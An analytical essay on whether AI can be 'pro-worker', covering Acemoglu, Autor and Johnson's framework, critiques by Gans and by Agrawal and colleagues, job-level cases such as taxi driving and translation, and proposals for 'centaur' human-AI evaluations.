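In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to identify technology that avoids this ambiguity. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a high wage only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of training.

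Their five categories differ in their effects on the value of expertise and on labour's share, the part of income that goes to workers instead of owners.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of existing or new expertise | Labour's share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
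| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New-task-creating | Fibre optics, which electricians must learn to install | Up | Up | Yes |

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's training. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, which makes them more capable but also lets novices compete for work that only experienced mechanics used to do. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It is the only one that is unambiguously good for workers, because almost nobody does that job yet, so mechanics gain valuable expertise without taking work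 from anyone else.

Acemoglu and colleagues also use new tasks to explain why centuries of automation have not driven labour's share towards zero. Across the US economy, that share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even as companies automated a great deal of work, because people took on new jobs that required new expertise. But in US manufacturing it fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016.

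Workers who lose old tasks do not necessarily get the new ones. After 1980, automation displaced mainly production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports similar findings from a study of census and other data. Younger and relatively well-educated people do a disproportionate share of new work, and the extra pay it brings shrinks over time.

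New tasks also help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and automation already threatens many of them. Acemoglu and colleagues say these jobs were closer to more of the same work than to new work, since they required little expertise. But even new tasks that require expertise would offer little protection if AI could learn them as quickly as a trainee. The case for pro-worker AI therefore depends partly on Acemoglu and colleagues' judgement that machines are still far from outperforming people at everything.

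They also argue that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool can be useful even if it makes mistakes. A stethoscope, for example, helps doctors without replacing their judgement. This is true, but an unreliable assistant creates work for whoever checks it. The teams in the experiments also did worse, on average, than their better member did alone.

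### Why companies might automate too much

If pro-worker tools make workers more productive, companies should want to buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies might not. The most precise involves rents, meaning pay above the minimum a worker would accept. Suppose a worker at a very profitable company would accept $50 an hour but has enough bargaining power to get $70, and a machine can do the same work for $60. Replacing the worker saves the company $10 an hour, but the worker loses $20. The economy loses $10, because the machine uses $60 of resources to replace labour worth $50 elsewhere.

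Developers may have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups often design products that those companies might want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is to exceed every human ability.

They acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of the problem's size, and that they rely on anecdotal evidence for the claim that much AI development aims at automation. They also consider that pro-worker tools may be less profitable, but doubt that this fully explains the problem.

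They propose nine policies. Four concern the government's own spending and staff:

- use public influence over health care and education to encourage tools that support teachers and medical workers
- hire AI experts to advise government agencies
- fund research on how AI can collaborate with workers
- award some funding through competitions, so that failed ideas don't keep receiving money

The other five proposals would change the rules for companies and workers. The government would tax hiring and equipment equally, enforce antitrust law more strictly, and give workers a say in how employers use AI. It would also protect people whose work companies use to train AI, and loosen licensing rules so that, for example, nurse practitioners could do more of what doctors do. Loosening licensing would spread expertise more widely, and Acemoglu and colleagues classify the effect of that on workers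 as ambiguous.

### Critics of the distinction

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in 2026 that he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was. He sees a paradox in defining it as technology that expands workers' capabilities and makes their expertise more valuable, since expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. When few people could read and write, for example, those who could did very well. Universal education removed that advantage, yet few would say it was bad for workers.

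Although Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a technology can be worth having without being pro-worker, Gans's objection shows that the label is a poor guide to policy. If universal education doesn't qualify, a government that promoted only unambiguously pro-worker technology would miss some of the best ways to help workers.

Gans also doubts that anyone can classify a tool as pro-worker in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI aid that would help teachers tailor lessons to each student, but such a tool might also let more people teach well, increasing competition for teaching jobs. The difficulty is clearer in another of their examples, where they call an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks potentially pro-worker, but not the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technologically similar, and say that the difference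 lies in the intention behind them.

His last complaint is that economists should identify a market failure before recommending a remedy, as they did when they found that fossil fuel prices left out the cost of pollution. In his view, none of the nine policies is obviously connected to such a failure. This criticism seems too harsh for the tax proposal, which directly addresses a known difference in how governments treat workers and machines. It is fairer for the proposals on government expertise and licensing.

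Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Avi Goldfarb had already argued in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automation and augmentation are not opposites, because automating some tasks can augment workers elsewhere. Their model in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) shows how this can happen.

In an example with made-up numbers, a product sells for $100 and requires two tasks, one of which takes a rare skill. Three workers have two hours each, and only one has the skill. That worker spends an hour on each task, makes one product and earns up to $100. The other two are too slow at the skilled task to be worth hiring, so they earn $60 each elsewhere.

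Now an AI takes over the skilled task at a cost of $40 per product, and all three workers can spend both hours on the other task. Dividing the work between a person and a machine lowers productivity by 30%, so each worker makes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 products. That leaves

1.4 × ($100 − $40) = $84 per worker

The skilled worker loses $16, the other two gain $24 each, and total earnings rise from $220 to $252. The AI has automated one worker's skill and augmented the other two, which Agrawal and colleagues call a Turing Transformation. If the skilled worker had been the only one available, adopting the AI would have lowered total earnings from $100 to $84, which would be a Turing Trap.

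The benefit to most workers depends on their receiving the full $84. Agrawal and colleagues assume they will, because every worker is now in demand. But if companies could find enough people willing to work for $60, they could keep the remaining $24. The two unskilled workers would then gain nothing, and the skilled one would lose $40. The model shows that automation can help most workers, but it doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power.

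Both sides discuss taxi driving. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same ability. Agrawal and colleagues present this as a Turing Transformation, because people who could already drive no longer needed the rare skill. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it lowered the value of what drivers knew.

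They report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text gives the increase as around 60%, but these counts, from a note, imply 170%.) Over the same period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average across the economy. Combining the two changes, drivers' total earnings more than doubled relative to average pay:

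(780 × 55) / (289 × 67) = 2.2

This overstates the benefit, because many of the new drivers would have earned some income elsewhere. The two groups of economists largely agree about what happened, but they disagree about how to weigh established drivers' losses against new opportunities for others, and no definition of augmentation can settle that.

### What has happened in particular jobs

Translation looks like a straightforward case of replacement. As AI translation improved, employment of professional translators in the United States declined modestly, according to a 2025 report that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. They expect the best translators to remain in demand for work such as diplomacy and books, but that demand would not help someone who used to translate instruction manuals.

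A food delivery platform in China provides a more hopeful example. Its drivers have to call customers to get into locked buildings, which puts drivers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech. A 2025 study found that the gap in customer reviews disappeared and that drivers with hearing impairments began to outperform others, in line with their greater experience. Acemoglu and colleagues count the chatbot as pro-worker, but it also fits Agrawal and colleagues' argument, because it helped these drivers by automating one of their tasks.

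Engineers at Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, use an AI assistant to draft maintenance reports, reportedly in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but say no data exist on its effect on wages. As the elasticity example shows, halving the time a task takes could lead to more jobs or fewer.

The software study by Demirer and colleagues gives some reason to expect fewer programmers, since developers released more apps but total use of new apps did not rise. However, the study measured output, not employment, and companies may employ programmers for reasons that have little to do with apps.

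These cases show that AI can both replace and help workers, but not whether augmentation leads to better jobs overall. To find out, researchers would have to compare pay and employment in occupations where AI mostly does the work with those where it mostly assists, while accounting for differences in demand. They would also have to follow the people who lost their jobs, since new jobs in a growing occupation may go to other people. Acemoglu and colleagues make no such comparison for AI, and most of their employment evidence comes from earlier technologies.

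### Centaur evaluations

Brynjolfsson has also proposed changing what AI researchers measure. Developers work to improve scores on standard tests called benchmarks, most of which give the AI a task to do alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They expect these tests to steer development towards augmentation and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also want researchers to shift their attention to the performance of human-AI teams.

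The project's website, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains how such an evaluation would work. Its designers have to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. They also set limits on human time and computing. If K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends, the score with a given model is

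Y = f(K, L)

Suppose the task is to find hidden problems in an insurance contract. The designers randomly assign people to work alone or with one of several models for 20 minutes, and also test each model by itself. For one model, the results might be:

- person alone, f(0, 20): 50 points
- AI alone, f(K, 0): 70 points
- person and AI, f(K, 20): 76 points

The AI raises the person's score by 26 points, from 50 to 76, and the person raises the AI's by 6, from 70 to 76. An ordinary benchmark would report only the AI's score of 70. The designers can also vary the time limit to estimate how much each extra minute adds. If the team scores 74 after 10 minutes, each of the next 10 minutes adds 0.2 points.

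The tests could use paid online workers, customers of an existing product, or contestants in a public competition. The cheapest way to start would be to open existing benchmarks to human-AI teams. Tasks designed for collaboration might be closer to real work.

Cost is a serious obstacle. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of two models with 50 people per model has a margin of error of about 8 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 770 people per model. At $10 per person, testing each model on one task would cost $7,700, and much more if the participants had to be lawyers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that simulated people could make early versions cheaper, but no simulator is widely trusted.

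The result is also hard to repeat. People differ in their skill at the task and at using AI, and they can improve with practice, as the raters in the fact-checking study seem to have done. If a new model scored a few points higher than one tested a year earlier, the improvement might come entirely from the participants. A fair comparison would require retesting the old model alongside the new one, which roughly doubles the cost.

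Adoption is at an early stage. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real labour-market tasks, cites the proposal to explain why its design includes people as well as AI agents.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker AI model in place of human participants to avoid their cost. In one condition, each model under test does a work task itself. In the other, it writes advice for the weaker model, which then does the task. A panel of AI judges compares the results without seeing which model was responsible. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models, and only one model's advice improved the results on average.

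This only weakly supports the case for testing assistance separately. If the leading models were close in ability, small differences could change the winner even if the same skills mattered in both conditions. More importantly, CentaurBench tests whether AI can assist a weak model, so its results may not apply to people. A weak model may follow bad advice that a person would ignore, or fail to use good advice that a person would understand.

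Even a well-run centaur evaluation with human participants might not steer development in the direction Brynjolfsson wants. If a new model lets people reach the same score in 5 minutes instead of 20, it will do very well on the test, but an employer could also use it to get the same work done with a quarter of the staff. Ranking models by how much the person adds would create a different problem, because a developer could raise a model's ranking by making it worse. A weak model that scores 40 alone and 60 with a person would rank above the model in the contract example, because the person adds 20 points instead of 6, even though the team in that example scored 76.
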